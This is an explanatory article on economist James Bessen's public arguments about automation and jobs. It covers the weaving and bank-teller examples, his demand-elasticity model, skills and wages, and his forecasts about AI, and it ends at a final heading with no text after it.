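# James Bessen's public arguments about automation, AI and large firms

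## Who James Bessen is and the economics behind his public arguments

James Bessen is an economist at Boston University School of Law, where he directs the Technology & Policy Research Initiative, a centre that studies innovation and its effects on work and competition. He came to economics from the software business. In 1983, at a community newspaper in Philadelphia, he developed what his *Curriculum Vitae* describes as the first desktop-publishing program to show a page on screen as it would look in print. According to the biographical entry *James Bessen*, he founded Bestinfo to sell the program, and the computer firm Intergraph bought the company in 1993. He earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 1972, took graduate courses in economics, and has taught at Boston University since 2004.

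Bessen's book *Learning by Doing* (2015) argues that people learn the skills for a major new technology slowly, and largely on the job. *The New Goliaths* (2022) is about large firms that use their own software to dominate industries. In public, he argues that automation can add jobs in an industry when demand for its product grows enough, that skills and wages are the harder problem, and that large firms' in-house software now holds back their rivals. The first claim rests on ordinary price theory, and he has tested it mainly on two centuries of data from the American cotton cloth, steel and car industries.

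### Where he has made his case

Bessen's popular writing on automation goes back to 2013, when he wrote for Slate's Future Tense blog and for newspaper blogs. According to Robohub's *Don’t blame technology for persistent unemployment* (2013), the Slate piece used the examples of textile workers and telephone operators to dispute the idea that technology causes unemployment. Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong* (2013) applauded it. In Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus* (2013), a columnist objected to arguing that because workers came through the Industrial Revolution, they will come through the digital one too. That is a fair objection to a bare historical analogy, and in his later research Bessen tries to say when the analogy should hold.

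Bessen wrote for the International Monetary Fund's magazine in March 2015, for The Atlantic in January 2016 and for Harvard Business Review around the same time. In 2019 he summarised his main paper on jobs for VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research, and the World Economic Forum republished the column that September as *Automation and jobs* (2019). In January 2020 the Brookings Institution published Bessen, Goos and colleagues' *Automation* (2020), a policy guide he wrote with three economists based in the Netherlands. MIT Technology Review published his argument about big firms' technology in February 2022. He also appeared on podcasts from 2016 to 2024.

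The centre's website mixes Bessen's own articles with coverage of him, so anyone collecting his articles there has to check the bylines. The centre lists *The Automation Paradox*, his Atlantic article, under his name as commentary, but gives a posting date of May 2017, more than a year after it appeared. It files a Wall Street Journal item, *Fear Not the Robot Apocalypse* (2017), under "In the News" and doesn't suggest that he wrote it, so the item is best read as coverage. The centre's April 2026 notice, *Will AI bring a “jobpocalypse”?* (2026), is also best read as coverage, since it reports that the Financial Times discussed his paper. Another of the centre's news pages, *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment*, lists interviews with him alongside articles in Gizmodo and Fast Company that only quote him.

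### Tasks and jobs

Much of the alarm Bessen was answering came from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Bessen replied in his 2015 IMF article, *Toil and Technology*, that a job will not necessarily disappear just because a computer can do some of its tasks. Under partial automation, machines take over some of an occupation's tasks and people keep the rest.

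In weaving, for example, a handloom weaver raised and lowered the lengthwise threads, sent the shuttle across and beat the new thread into the cloth. The first power looms did all of that, but a person still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and free stuck shuttles. Power looms let one person mind more machines. According to Bessen's *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), an American weaver used one handloom in 1802 and seven or eight power looms in 1902.

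In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), a chapter in an economics volume on AI, Bessen examined how often automation eliminates a whole occupation rather than only part of its work. He traced the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010. Most still existed in some form. Some had vanished because people stopped wanting the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because a newer technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). He found one case, elevator operators, where automation largely explained the disappearance.

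The count is striking but narrow. It includes only occupations that disappeared, and an occupation can lose nine tenths of its workers and still be on the census list. It also depends on attributing the loss of telegraph operators to obsolescence rather than automation, a distinction that would have mattered little to the operators. The count does show that machines seldom took over all of a job in those sixty years. This matters because the rest of Bessen's reasoning applies only where people keep some of the work.

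He distinguishes replacement, in which the work disappears overall, from what he calls displacement, in which workers move to other jobs that need new skills. He thinks the outcome is mostly displacement. The distinction between tasks and jobs has since become common in the debate about AI, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, is based on it.

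### The weaving arithmetic

When machines do part of the work, each unit of output needs less labour, so the number of jobs depends on how many more units people buy. Bessen's favourite example is weaving, though he is best known for his example of bank tellers. During the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth.

Employment in weaving equals the yards woven times the labour per yard. If the labour per yard falls by 98 percent, a mill must sell fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers, and more than that to need additional ones. Bessen wrote in Slate, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, that textile jobs quadrupled. With a 98 percent fall in labour per yard, that would take a 200-fold rise in output.

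His other figures are lower. On a podcast of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, he said that machines raised output per worker 20 times over the century (ITIF's *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor, With James Bessen*). That is a saving of 95 percent rather than 98, and the three-point difference lowers the break-even point from fifty times the output to twenty. His academic work gives two more figures, along with a hundredfold rise in American consumption of cotton cloth to compare them with.

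| Bessen's figure for the nineteenth century | Labour left per unit of output | Jobs if output rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 98 percent less labour to weave a yard (Bessen, IMF magazine) | 2 percent | 2 times as many |
| Labour productivity in cotton textiles up nearly 30-fold (Bessen, chapter on AI) | just over 3 percent | a little over 3 times |
| Over 25 times the cloth per hour of weaving, 1802 to 1902 (Bessen, 2008 draft) | under 4 percent | just under 4 times |
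| Output per worker up 20 times (ITIF podcast) | 5 percent | 5 times |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Weaving is only one stage of textile production, and productivity grew at different rates in spinning and the other stages. Output per worker also rises more slowly than output per hour when working hours shorten. Neither point fully reconciles 98 percent with the 25-fold figure, since both figures cover weaving alone, and *Toil and Technology* doesn't explain how the 98 percent was derived. It is probably safest to treat that number as the top of a range. The direction of the result is the same under all four figures, because the hundredfold increase in cloth exceeds the productivity gain each one implies.

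Families once made much of their cloth at home, and Bessen's employment series leaves out household labour, so some of the growth in mill jobs was work that had moved from homes to mills. Bessen's *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012) attributes much of the century's growth in output per hour to weavers who had become better at the job and spent less time monitoring their looms. By his research, then, the popular claim that looms "automated" 98 percent of the labour overstates the machines' contribution.

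### Why industry employment rises and then falls

Cloth sales grew so much because cloth became cheap while people still had very little of it. Economists use the elasticity of demand to measure how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price. Demand is elastic when quantity changes by a larger percentage than price, and inelastic when it changes by a smaller one.

Bessen turned this into a model in "Automation and Jobs: When Technology Boosts Employment", which he circulated from 2017 and published in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2019. Let *A* be the cloth one worker produces and *L* the number of workers, so that output is *A* × *L*. Competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of a yard, *p* = *w*/*A*, where *w* is the wage. If buyers want the quantity *D*(*p*) at that price, the industry employs

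*L* = *D*(*p*) / *A*

A rise in *A* therefore lowers the price, which increases *D*, but it also reduces the labour needed for any given *D*. Bessen shows that a 1 percent rise in productivity changes employment by about ε − 1 percent, where ε is the elasticity of demand. So productivity growth increases employment in the industry if ε is above one and reduces it if ε is below one.

The elasticity changes as prices fall, which produces the rise and fall. Bessen borrowed this explanation from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently in different uses. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set, then a third. Bessen writes in the VoxEU column *Automation and jobs* that by the middle of the twentieth century closets were full and the extra cloth went into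 curtains and upholstery. Demand had become saturated, meaning that buyers had nearly all they wanted and lower prices brought few extra sales.

If the values buyers place on different uses of cloth follow an exponential distribution, with many low-value uses and few high-value ones, the elasticity of demand is proportional to the price. It starts above one when cloth is expensive and falls through one towards zero as the price drops. Employment peaks when the elasticity equals one, at which point people buy about 37 percent of the cloth they would take if it were free. Bessen proves that the elasticity also passes through one under normal, lognormal and uniform distributions, which is why he expects the same pattern in many industries.

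He used the lognormal distribution for his estimates. In the November 2017 draft of *Automation and Jobs*, the elasticity of demand falls from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for motor vehicles. So a 1 percent gain in productivity added about 1.1 percent to cotton employment in 1810 but cut it by almost 1 percent in 1995.

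The fitted curves follow actual consumption very closely, but productivity and consumption both moved fairly smoothly for a century, and smooth trends are easy to match. When Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the equation, the predictions for textiles and steel hardly changed. He took this as reassurance about a possible statistical bias. It also means that the calendar year predicts cloth consumption about as well as productivity does, so the fit alone cannot show that cheaper cloth caused the boom. The timing is better evidence, because consumption took off after the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. From 1810 to 2011, output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold while income per head rose thirtyfold, which makes falling prices a more plausible cause than rising incomes.

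Bessen argues that the pace of automation affects how fast employment changes, while the elasticity of demand determines whether it rises or falls. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued instead that rapid productivity growth raises the demand for labour and mediocre growth lowers it. Bessen answers that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when those industries were hiring in the nineteenth century and when they were shrinking in the late twentieth.

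Bessen's model also allows for job losses, and it applied to American textiles and steel throughout their decline. Between 1950 and 2011, textiles lost 334,000 production jobs and steel lost 450,000. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the textile losses and 80 percent of the steel losses to productivity growth that demand no longer offset. Trade mattered more in textiles later. Productivity growth explains only about a third of the textile jobs lost after 1995, and he attributes most of the rest to foreign competition, which led to the collapse of the mills' customers, American clothing makers.

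The gains depend on conditions that may not hold. Prices must fall, as they did in cotton and steel, but a firm that faces little competition can keep the savings instead. People must still do part of the work, because extra demand creates no jobs in an occupation that is completely automated. Markets also become saturated, and faster technical progress saturates them sooner, which is one reason Bessen limits his analysis of AI to the next ten or twenty years. The model covers employment only in the industry that automates, so it doesn't show whether a weaver who loses a job there finds another elsewhere.

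It is hard to tell which side of the peak a current industry is on, and the elasticity is much easier to estimate afterwards. Bessen tried an indirect test in the 2017 draft. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Across American industries from 1984 to 2007, greater computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing and with job growth about 1 percent a year faster in other industries. When he allowed for fixed differences between industries, the gap between the two groups remained, but both estimates turned negative and became much less precise. The test therefore gives stronger support to his claim that demand shapes the effect of automation than to the more optimistic claim that computers were adding jobs outside manufacturing.

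## Bank tellers and the claim that automation can add jobs

Bessen's model is based on cloth, steel and cars, but most people who have heard of his work know it for the example of bank tellers. He collected figures from scattered sources and found that the number of tellers had not fallen despite the automated teller machine (ATM). The machine seems designed to replace tellers, and President Obama cited it in a June 2011 interview as an example of businesses getting by with fewer workers. The economist Timothy Taylor quoted the remark in *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), on his blog Conversable Economist, and admitted that he too would have guessed that teller numbers fell.

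### The story and its arithmetic

American banks began installing ATMs in the 1970s and added them quickly from the mid-1990s, until the country had more than 400,000. In his 2015 article for the IMF's magazine, Bessen reported that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for market share opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services.

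Cutting the average urban branch from 20 tellers to 13 while increasing the number of branches by 43 percent leaves 0.65 × 1.43, or about 0.93, of the original tellers, a 7 percent fall. Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep the number of urban tellers level. Rounding can't account for the whole fall, since even averages of 19.5 and 13.5 tellers would give 0.99. In a spoken version quoted in Religion & Liberty Online's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen starts from 21 tellers, which makes the fall about 11 percent. The figures leave out branches outside cities, so the national total could still have grown. They explain only why a deep cut in tellers per branch did not become a deep cut in the occupation.

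In the IMF article, Bessen wrote that teller jobs "did not decrease", which fits the data, but his later wording is looser. In "The Automation Paradox", published in The Atlantic in January 2016, he wrote that the number of tellers and cashiers "grew" after machines took over some of their tasks. On the ITIF podcast in August 2020, he said that teller numbers "went up" after banks invested heavily in ATMs.

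Bessen's chart in the IMF article runs from 1970 to 2010, and in the caption he claimed only that the number of tellers did not drop. Taylor read the chart as showing a steady number of tellers, with a slight rise. The rise looks larger or smaller depending on the starting year. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, shows the number doubling from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) shows a rise of 5 percent, from 500,000 tellers in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs went from 60,000 to 352,000.

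If those counts are comparable, most of the growth came before 1985, when there were few ATMs. A footnote in Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) describes a similar pattern in bank employment, which surged from the 1970s to the early 1980s, fell during the savings and loan crisis through the 1990s, and then recovered. Bessen calculates that teller employment, measured in full-time equivalents, grew 2.0 percent a year after 2000. So "went up" is true of the years after 2000 and of the whole period since 1970, but "did not decrease" better describes the years when ATMs spread fastest.

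### What deregulation contributed

Cheaper branches were only one reason banks opened more. Taylor pointed out in 2015 that many states were relaxing their limits on branches during the 1980s and 1990s. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, only 14 states allowed banks to branch within the state in the mid-1970s, and all but five did by 1990. A 1994 federal law then opened the whole country to branch banking. The number of commercial bank offices rose from 57,227 in 1984 to a peak of 90,117 in 2008.

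Bessen doesn't dispute this. In the spoken version he said banks wanted more branches "in part because of deregulation", and in his footnote he attributed part of the earlier surge in bank employment to it. He left deregulation out of both the IMF article and The Atlantic, where he explained the expansion entirely by cheaper branches.

The omission matters because the growth in branches is the only thing that offsets the loss of tellers per branch. If deregulation accounts for half of the 43 percent increase, ATMs on their own would have left the number of urban tellers about 21 percent below where it started. But deregulation may also explain part of the drop from 20 to 13 tellers per branch, because a bank that spreads the same customers over more branches needs fewer tellers at each one, even without ATMs. These figures therefore can't isolate the effect of ATMs. A flat total is compatible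 with ATMs having saved teller jobs, and also with their having held back growth that deregulation would otherwise have produced.

The comparison with weaving is also loose. People bought far more cloth when it became cheap, but banks opened branches partly to win customers from one another, which creates teller jobs even if people don't do more banking.

### How typical the tellers were

Bessen suggested in the 2016 paper that the ATM might be "more a representative example than an exception". *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, a November 2015 draft of the same paper (Bessen 2015), found that cashier jobs grew 2.1 percent a year from 1980 to 2013, even though barcode scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 percent. Software began sorting documents for lawsuits in the late 1990s, yet paralegal and legal support jobs grew 1.1 percent a year from 2000, compared with 0.6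 percent for the whole workforce. Another of his examples, sales workers in the age of online shopping, is weaker, since their jobs grew only 0.4 percent a year.

In the 2016 paper, Bessen also contrasts the census count in which elevator operators stood out with the forecast by Frey and Osborne, who had classified 37 occupations as fully automatable with 2013 technology, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. None of the 37 had been completely automated by 2016, though three years is a short time to test a forecast about the next decade or two.

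To get beyond examples, Bessen followed 317 occupations through the censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000 and a census survey of 2013. His measure of automation was the share of workers in each occupation who told government surveys, taken between 1984 and 2003, that they used a computer at work. Leaving out the control variables, he estimated

job growth = *α* × *U* + *β* × *X*

for each occupation in each industry. *U* is computer use in the occupation itself and *X* is computer use across its industry, weighted by wages. The first coefficient captures whether an occupation grows faster when its own workers use computers, and the second whether it loses work when other people in the industry use them.

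At the average level of computer use, an occupation's own computer use was associated with 1.7 percent more job growth a year. Substitution between occupations offset most of that, leaving a net 0.45 percent. Graphic designers with desktop-publishing software, for example, took over the work of typesetters. In a September 2016 column for VoxEU, Bessen described the pattern as people using machines to replace other people, and cautioned that the association was "not necessarily causal".

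That caution is needed because well-paid occupations use computers more and may have grown for other reasons. The measure is also rough. It had a correlation of 0.45 with experts' ratings of how automated each occupation is, so the two share only about a fifth of their variation. And because the method compares occupations with one another, it could easily miss anything that raised or lowered employment in all of them.

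Bessen's estimates also changed between drafts. In November 2015 he estimated an effect of 0.9 percent from the occupation's own computers and a net effect of −0.07 percent. The Atlantic relied on these results when it called the net effect "a wash". In his May 2016 draft, the figures were 1.7 and 0.45 percent. In both drafts, computer-using occupations grew faster, and much of the gain came at the expense of other occupations. Bessen's claim that computers had not caused large net job losses fits either draft, but a claim that they added jobs overall fits only the later one.

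### What happened to workers in the Netherlands

Job totals show little about what happened to the people who held the jobs. The best evidence on those workers comes from *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025). It uses a direct record of what firms spend on automation, which American data lack, covering the whole Dutch private sector outside finance. Firms tend to automate in occasional large bursts. The economists tracked workers who were already at a firm before such a burst, and compared them with workers at firms that were not automating at the time.

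Automation made these workers more likely to leave their employer, and it cost them income. In a July 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues estimate the loss over five years at 10 percent of one year's earnings, or about five weeks' pay. In the published article, they report that the harm was greater at smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers. In an interview for Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, Bessen said that most of those who left found similar jobs without a pay cut, and that the burden came from time out of work. This is what he means by displacement. The average loss is modest, but a few workers may have lost much more.

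Bessen also told Charter that employment at the automating firms was growing. That is accurate, but it makes automation itself look too good for jobs. In a companion paper, *Firm-Level Automation*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found that firms that automate grow faster than firms that don't, but their job growth slows markedly around the time they automate. Most likely, growing firms are the ones that invest in automation, and their hiring then slows. A study of individual firms also can't show whether the growing ones took business and jobs from their rivals.

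Workers suffered no such losses when Dutch firms invested in computers, which appears consistent with Bessen's earlier finding that computers were not destroying jobs. But in 2016 he had used computer use as a proxy for automation, and the Dutch data suggest that the two affect workers differently. If so, the American results are mainly evidence about computers, and weaker evidence about automation than he supposed.

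### From economics to politics

Others had noticed that bank tellers survived the arrival of ATMs before Bessen published his book in 2015. The journalist Matt Yglesias had written about tellers and ATMs for Slate in December 2011. Bessen supplied the long data series and an explanation, and the economist David Autor presented both to a larger audience. In a TEDx talk transcribed on Amara, a subtitling site, Autor credited Bessen's book for the "startling fact" that teller numbers had roughly doubled in the 45 years since the ATM arrived. He counted from 1970, so the doubling includes growth from before most ATMs were installed. Scott Alexander quoted Autor's version in *Technological Unemployment* (2018), his review of the debate on Slate Star Codex.

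Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited bank tellers in 2017 as one reason he was a "denier" about technology eliminating jobs. City Journal's *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market?* claimed that teller employment "never even declined", which goes further than Bessen did in print and is doubtful even for the years he studied, given his footnote about the 1990s. Vice President J. D. Vance later applied the story to the present. When Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him about AI making people obsolete, Vance answered that there are more bank tellers today than when the ATM was created.

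Commentators were still using the example in August 2026. In a Fortune article, *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Schickling (2026) argued that AI and jobs were "still in an ATM phase". *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a column syndicated by Creators, repeated Bessen's 43 percent figure.

### The fall after 2010

By then teller employment had been falling for more than a decade. David Oks (2026), in the March post *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, counts 332,000 full-time tellers in the United States in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. He accepts that ATMs did not reduce teller employment. He argues that it fell later because banking apps on phones removed most customers' reason to visit a branch, whereas ATMs had done only part of a teller's job inside branches that still had a use for people. Branches per capita peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly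 30 percent, and Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

Oks's counts cover only full-time workers, so they can't be compared with the larger figures in older versions of the story. They would also exaggerate the job losses if banks moved tellers to part-time hours. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) gives 472,000 tellers in 2018, apparently full-time and part-time together, and calls that a rise of more than 10 percent since 2000. This implies fewer than 430,000 tellers in 2000, which is hard to reconcile with Econlife's 527,000 for 2002, so the two figures must come from different surveys.

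| Who is counted | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tellers | 1970 to 2010 | Just under 300,000 to about 600,000 | University of Michigan's Ford School |
| All tellers | 1985 to 2002 | 500,000 to 527,000 | Econlife |
| Full-time equivalents, from hours worked | From 2000 | Up 2.0 percent a year | Bessen, 2016 paper |
| All tellers, apparently | 2000 to 2018 | Up more than 10 percent, to 472,000 | Brookings |
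| Full-time tellers only | 2010 to 2022 | 332,000 to 164,000 | Oks |

The number of tellers clearly fell after 2010. It dropped by about a fifth, from the Ford School's figure of 600,000 to 472,000 in 2018, a large decline though smaller than the fall in full-time jobs. Vance's claim is harder to judge than Oks allows. Oks replies that there are now far fewer tellers than when the ATM was created, but his graph begins in 2000. On the broad count, there were still many more tellers in 2018 than in 1970. Vance may therefore have been right about the comparison he made, at least until recently, while giving a misleading picture of an occupation that had been shrinking for most of the 2010s.

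The case for blaming the phone is good, though it rests mainly on timing and bankers' statements. The number of branches began to fall around 2008 and 2009, before most customers had a banking app, so the financial crisis may have started a decline that phones then continued. But the pattern of closures supports Oks. The Richmond Fed (2025), a regional bank of the US central bank, found that branches are disappearing faster in areas with more financially sophisticated households, which one would expect to switch to an app first.

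### Whether the fall refutes Bessen

This doesn't refute Bessen's 2015 claim that teller jobs had not decreased as ATMs spread, which was correct. He had never promised that such jobs would last, and in the 2016 VoxEU column he warned that computers might eventually reduce employment, as automated weaving had. Oks's criticism applies to people who kept telling the story as though it were still true, and to some extent that includes Bessen. When he told it on the podcast in August 2020, he didn't mention that full-time teller jobs had been declining for most of a decade.

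Still, the tellers' decline supports his model less than the phrase "it allows for job losses" suggests. In the model, such losses come from saturated demand, but demand for cheap branches was not saturated; customers found another way to bank. Bessen's 2016 paper treats changes of this kind as separate from automation. He sets aside technologies that make a service obsolete or shift the work to the customer, such as the airline ticket kiosk, because he sees no particular reason to expect major job losses overall from them. Mobile banking belongs in that category. The ATM arguably does too, since customers do the work a teller used to do, yet he counts it as automation.

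The distinction keeps his theory intact but makes it somewhat less useful. Partial automation may seldom end an occupation, but a teller can still lose the job to a technology that falls outside the definition.

Kevin Drum, the Mother Jones columnist, objected in 2013 that the failure of past predictions of mass unemployment proves little. The teller example gives him some support. Anyone who predicted in 1975 that machines would replace bank tellers was wrong for 35 years, but that record gave no warning in 2010 that half the full-time jobs would be gone by 2022. Bessen can reply that he relies on a mechanism as well as a track record, and that one can check whether its conditions hold. They seemed to hold for tellers in 2010, when people still did much of the work and banks had spent two decades opening branches. But he had not listed the condition that failed, which was that customers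 would keep visiting branches.

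## Skills, wages and what he expects from AI

An industry can add jobs for decades without raising its workers' pay, and Bessen considers this a more pressing problem than unemployment. In *Learning by Doing*, Bessen (2015) starts from the puzzle that machines had taken over a great deal of work and raised profits in the previous thirty years, yet the American median wage had stagnated. In an interview about the book with Boston's public radio station (WBUR, 2015), he blamed the stagnation on how people learn the skills a new technology requires.

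Bessen thinks governments need to know whether automation is replacing workers, which would mean preparing for rising unemployment, or displacing them, which means helping them learn new skills. In his 2015 article for the IMF's magazine, he compared five broad groups of occupations and found that jobs had grown faster than the labour force in the three that used computers most. Only manufacturing had lost jobs overall, about 5 million in three decades, and job growth elsewhere had made up for the loss.

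### Why rival employers don't bid up pay

Bessen argues that major new technologies depend at first on learning by doing, or acquiring skill through experience on the job, because the knowledge changes too quickly for schools to teach. Each employer also sets up the technology in its own way, so experience at one firm may be worth little at the next, and applicants have no certificate to show a new employer what they can do.

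Suppose an experienced weaver is worth $1.50 a day to the mill that trained her and a beginner is worth $1. If other mills run different looms, or can't tell that she is experienced, they will offer her $1, and her own mill can keep her by paying slightly more. Once the mills use similar looms and recognise her experience, competition pushes her pay towards $1.50. Her skill stays the same in this invented example, and her pay rises only because other employers can now use it.

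Bessen says this happened in the American textile mills, which he discussed at length in EconTalk's *James Bessen on Learning by Doing* (2016). He said in BU Today's *More Options Needed for a Shot at the Good Life* that the early mills offered lectures and other cultural attractions to recruit intelligent young women, but many recruits could not do the work and left. Decades passed before mills could hire skilled workers instead of training them. In the EconTalk remarks collected in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from James Bessen*, he says skills became standardised after the Civil War. From then on, a weaver who thought one mill paid too little could find another that paid more.

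Factory wages had been flat for decades before that, then rose sharply. Two details support the explanation beyond the timing. Weavers' pay rose relative to other workers' pay, so general economic growth can't explain all of the increase. Productivity had also been climbing while wages were flat, so higher output was evidently not enough to raise pay. But this is one industry in one period, and the Civil War and its aftermath changed much else about the labour market.

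Bessen's modern example is graphic design, where print designers had to learn web design and then design for phones, while most schools kept teaching print. He reported in 2015 that the top tenth of designers earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates as freelancers, but the median designer's wage had stagnated for 30 years. The best designers had taught themselves the new skills and built reputations that employers could check, which served the same purpose as standard looms and recognised experience had for weavers.

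The designers' pay fits his explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. The internet lets a talented designer reach far more clients, which would raise pay at the top even if the median designer's skills were up to date.

### The dispute over a skills shortage

If too few people have the new skills, employers should have trouble hiring. Bessen cites a survey of 38,000 managers by the staffing company ManpowerGroup, in which 35 percent reported difficulty finding workers with the skills they needed. But managers have an obvious reason to complain about the supply of labour, and two economists had already disputed that there was a shortage.

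Peter Cappelli argued that the country had more educated workers than its jobs required. Bessen replied that years of schooling are the wrong measure, because the missing skills mostly concern new technology and people learn them at work. Gary Burtless of the Brookings Institution raised a harder objection. He argued that employers who can't fill a job can offer more money, and concluded that skilled workers were not scarce because the median wage was not rising. Bessen agreed that employers bid up pay for scarce skills but denied that the median worker has them. In his account, a shortage raises pay for the few who have learned the technology, while everyone else's pay stagnates or falls.

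That reply explains how a shortage can coexist with a flat median wage, but it also makes the shortage harder to detect, since stagnant pay no longer counts as evidence against it. Bessen therefore looked at pay within occupations. In office and health care jobs, the gap between the top tenth and the median had widened considerably. In occupations that use computers heavily, pay had also risen faster for experienced workers than for new hires, which is better evidence because it concerns experience directly. But it had risen faster for college graduates than for people who finished only high school too, so formal education seems to have kept more of its value than his emphasis on the shop floor might suggest.

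*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, offers a rival explanation that leaves out skills. It attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policies that weakened workers' bargaining position, and gives technology almost no role. The two accounts overlap, because a worker whose skills are worth nothing to other employers has little bargaining power, and Bessen also blames rules that keep people from changing jobs. They differ most over what would happen if those rules went away, since on Bessen's account many workers would still lack the skills that employers pay for.

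### Training, certification and mobility

Bessen therefore wants more money for vocational education and community colleges, which he thinks the United States has neglected in favour of four-year degrees. He especially likes work-study programmes that link a college with local employers. He also wants ways to certify what people have learned at work, and praised a plan by American materials-handling firms, which equip warehouses, for a national centre to certify such skills. The plan also called for more information sharing so that firms could standardise the technology itself.

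One of his examples shows how much the organisation of work matters. He told BU Today that licensed practical nurses in outpatient surgery clinics see the same narrow set of problems repeatedly and, after a few years, know how to respond to nearly all of them. They can then take on a front-line role that a hospital would give to a doctor. The nurses still need formal training, but they gain valuable experience quickly at the clinic.

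He also wants workers to be free to move. Noncompete agreements bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave, and by 2015, he said, they covered most technology workers and were spreading to yoga instructors and pizza shops. He prefers California, which mostly refuses to enforce them, to Massachusetts, which enforced them at the time. On the ITIF podcast in 2020 he named occupational licensing and housing as further obstacles. Licensing differs from the certification he favours, which helps workers prove a skill, because it forbids anyone without a licence to do the job.

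The standard defence of noncompetes is that they should make training a safer investment by stopping workers from leaving. Bessen's own argument partly supports this, since he says employers hesitate to pay for learning because workers leave. But he gives more weight to workers' incentives, arguing that people have little reason to master a technology if they can't take the skill to a better-paid job. He points to research that credits Silicon Valley's success partly to engineers moving between firms. That research is good evidence that mobility spreads knowledge, but weaker evidence about whether a warehouse or a clinic would train as many people if they could all leave the next day.

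### His statements on AI, 2015 to 2025

In 2015 Bessen responded to the prediction, which he attributed to the science-fiction writer and retired mathematics professor Vernor Vinge, among others, that computers would become smarter than people within about a decade. "Perhaps they are right," Bessen wrote, but many computer scientists were sceptical, and he thought mass unemployment unlikely in the immediate future. He expected AI to take over tasks in hundreds of occupations, but he expected people to keep reassuring nervous investors and guiding patients through hard medical choices. He wrote that computer scientists didn't foresee computers gaining these abilities soon. Within eight years people were asking chatbots for that kind of advice, although many may still prefer to hear it from a person.

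He sounded surer in August 2020, when Rob Atkinson, host of the ITIF podcast, asked him about claims that a general AI would take every job, including those of doctors and academics. "Certainly not in the next 10, 20 years," Bessen answered. Looking 50 or 100 years ahead, he was unsure whether general intelligence would arrive at all, but he expected creative and interpersonal work to become more important. His 10-to-20-year forecast ends between 2030 and 2040, so it is too early to judge.

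His reason was that AI was moving into health care and finance, where he suspected that people wanted much more than they were getting, so cheaper services would sell in larger quantities and sustain employment. He allowed that manufacturing might be different. Health care is a less secure example. Many people need more of it, but the demand model requires them to buy more when the price falls, and an insured patient may never see the price. If a hospital or an insurer keeps the savings from AI, people will still not get the care they need.

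On the same podcast, Bessen said technology had done too little for low-paid people whose work depends on dealing with others, such as teachers and home health workers. He hoped AI would give them better tools, which a teacher could use, for example, to plan lessons for each pupil. He also hoped their pay would come to reflect the added skill, but said it was too early to see evidence of this.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 didn't visibly change his view. In June 2023, he said in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue with James Bessen* that AI would change the nature of work and give people better tools. That November he told Charter that people who imagine machines automating entire jobs misunderstand both the technology and how complex jobs are. He said computers had been "coming after the white-collar jobs for 70 years," starting with routine tasks that someone could program. AI could now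 help with less routine tasks, he said, but "even that's pretty difficult."

Bessen appeared on two podcasts in May 2024. On the first, La planche à billets, he explained why automation sometimes increases employment and sometimes reduces it, according to his centre, the Technology & Policy Research Initiative. On the second, an investors' podcast that the centre lists as *Understanding the Tech Paradigm*, he said his "first inclination" was that AI would in many ways be "just like IT, but on steroids", as quoted by Antoine Buteau.

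Bessen's latest dated public statement on AI and jobs appears to be a January 2025 keynote for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The abstract, in the ILO's *What will AI do to our work?*, repeats that automation rarely replaces entire jobs and adds that the tasks left to people become more valuable and often need deeper skills. According to the ILO's *How reskilling for AI could unlock new and better jobs*, he called for lifelong learning and for institutions that make new skills "lead to higher pay". He also said that new technology had worked best where employers involved their workers in introducing it.

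The more recent news on his centre's website is about other people's use of his research. Buteau also describes a podcast episode in which Bessen treats spending on AI as a possible advantage for established firms. The episode is undated, so he may have spoken about AI since, though on a different question.

### How partial automation still is

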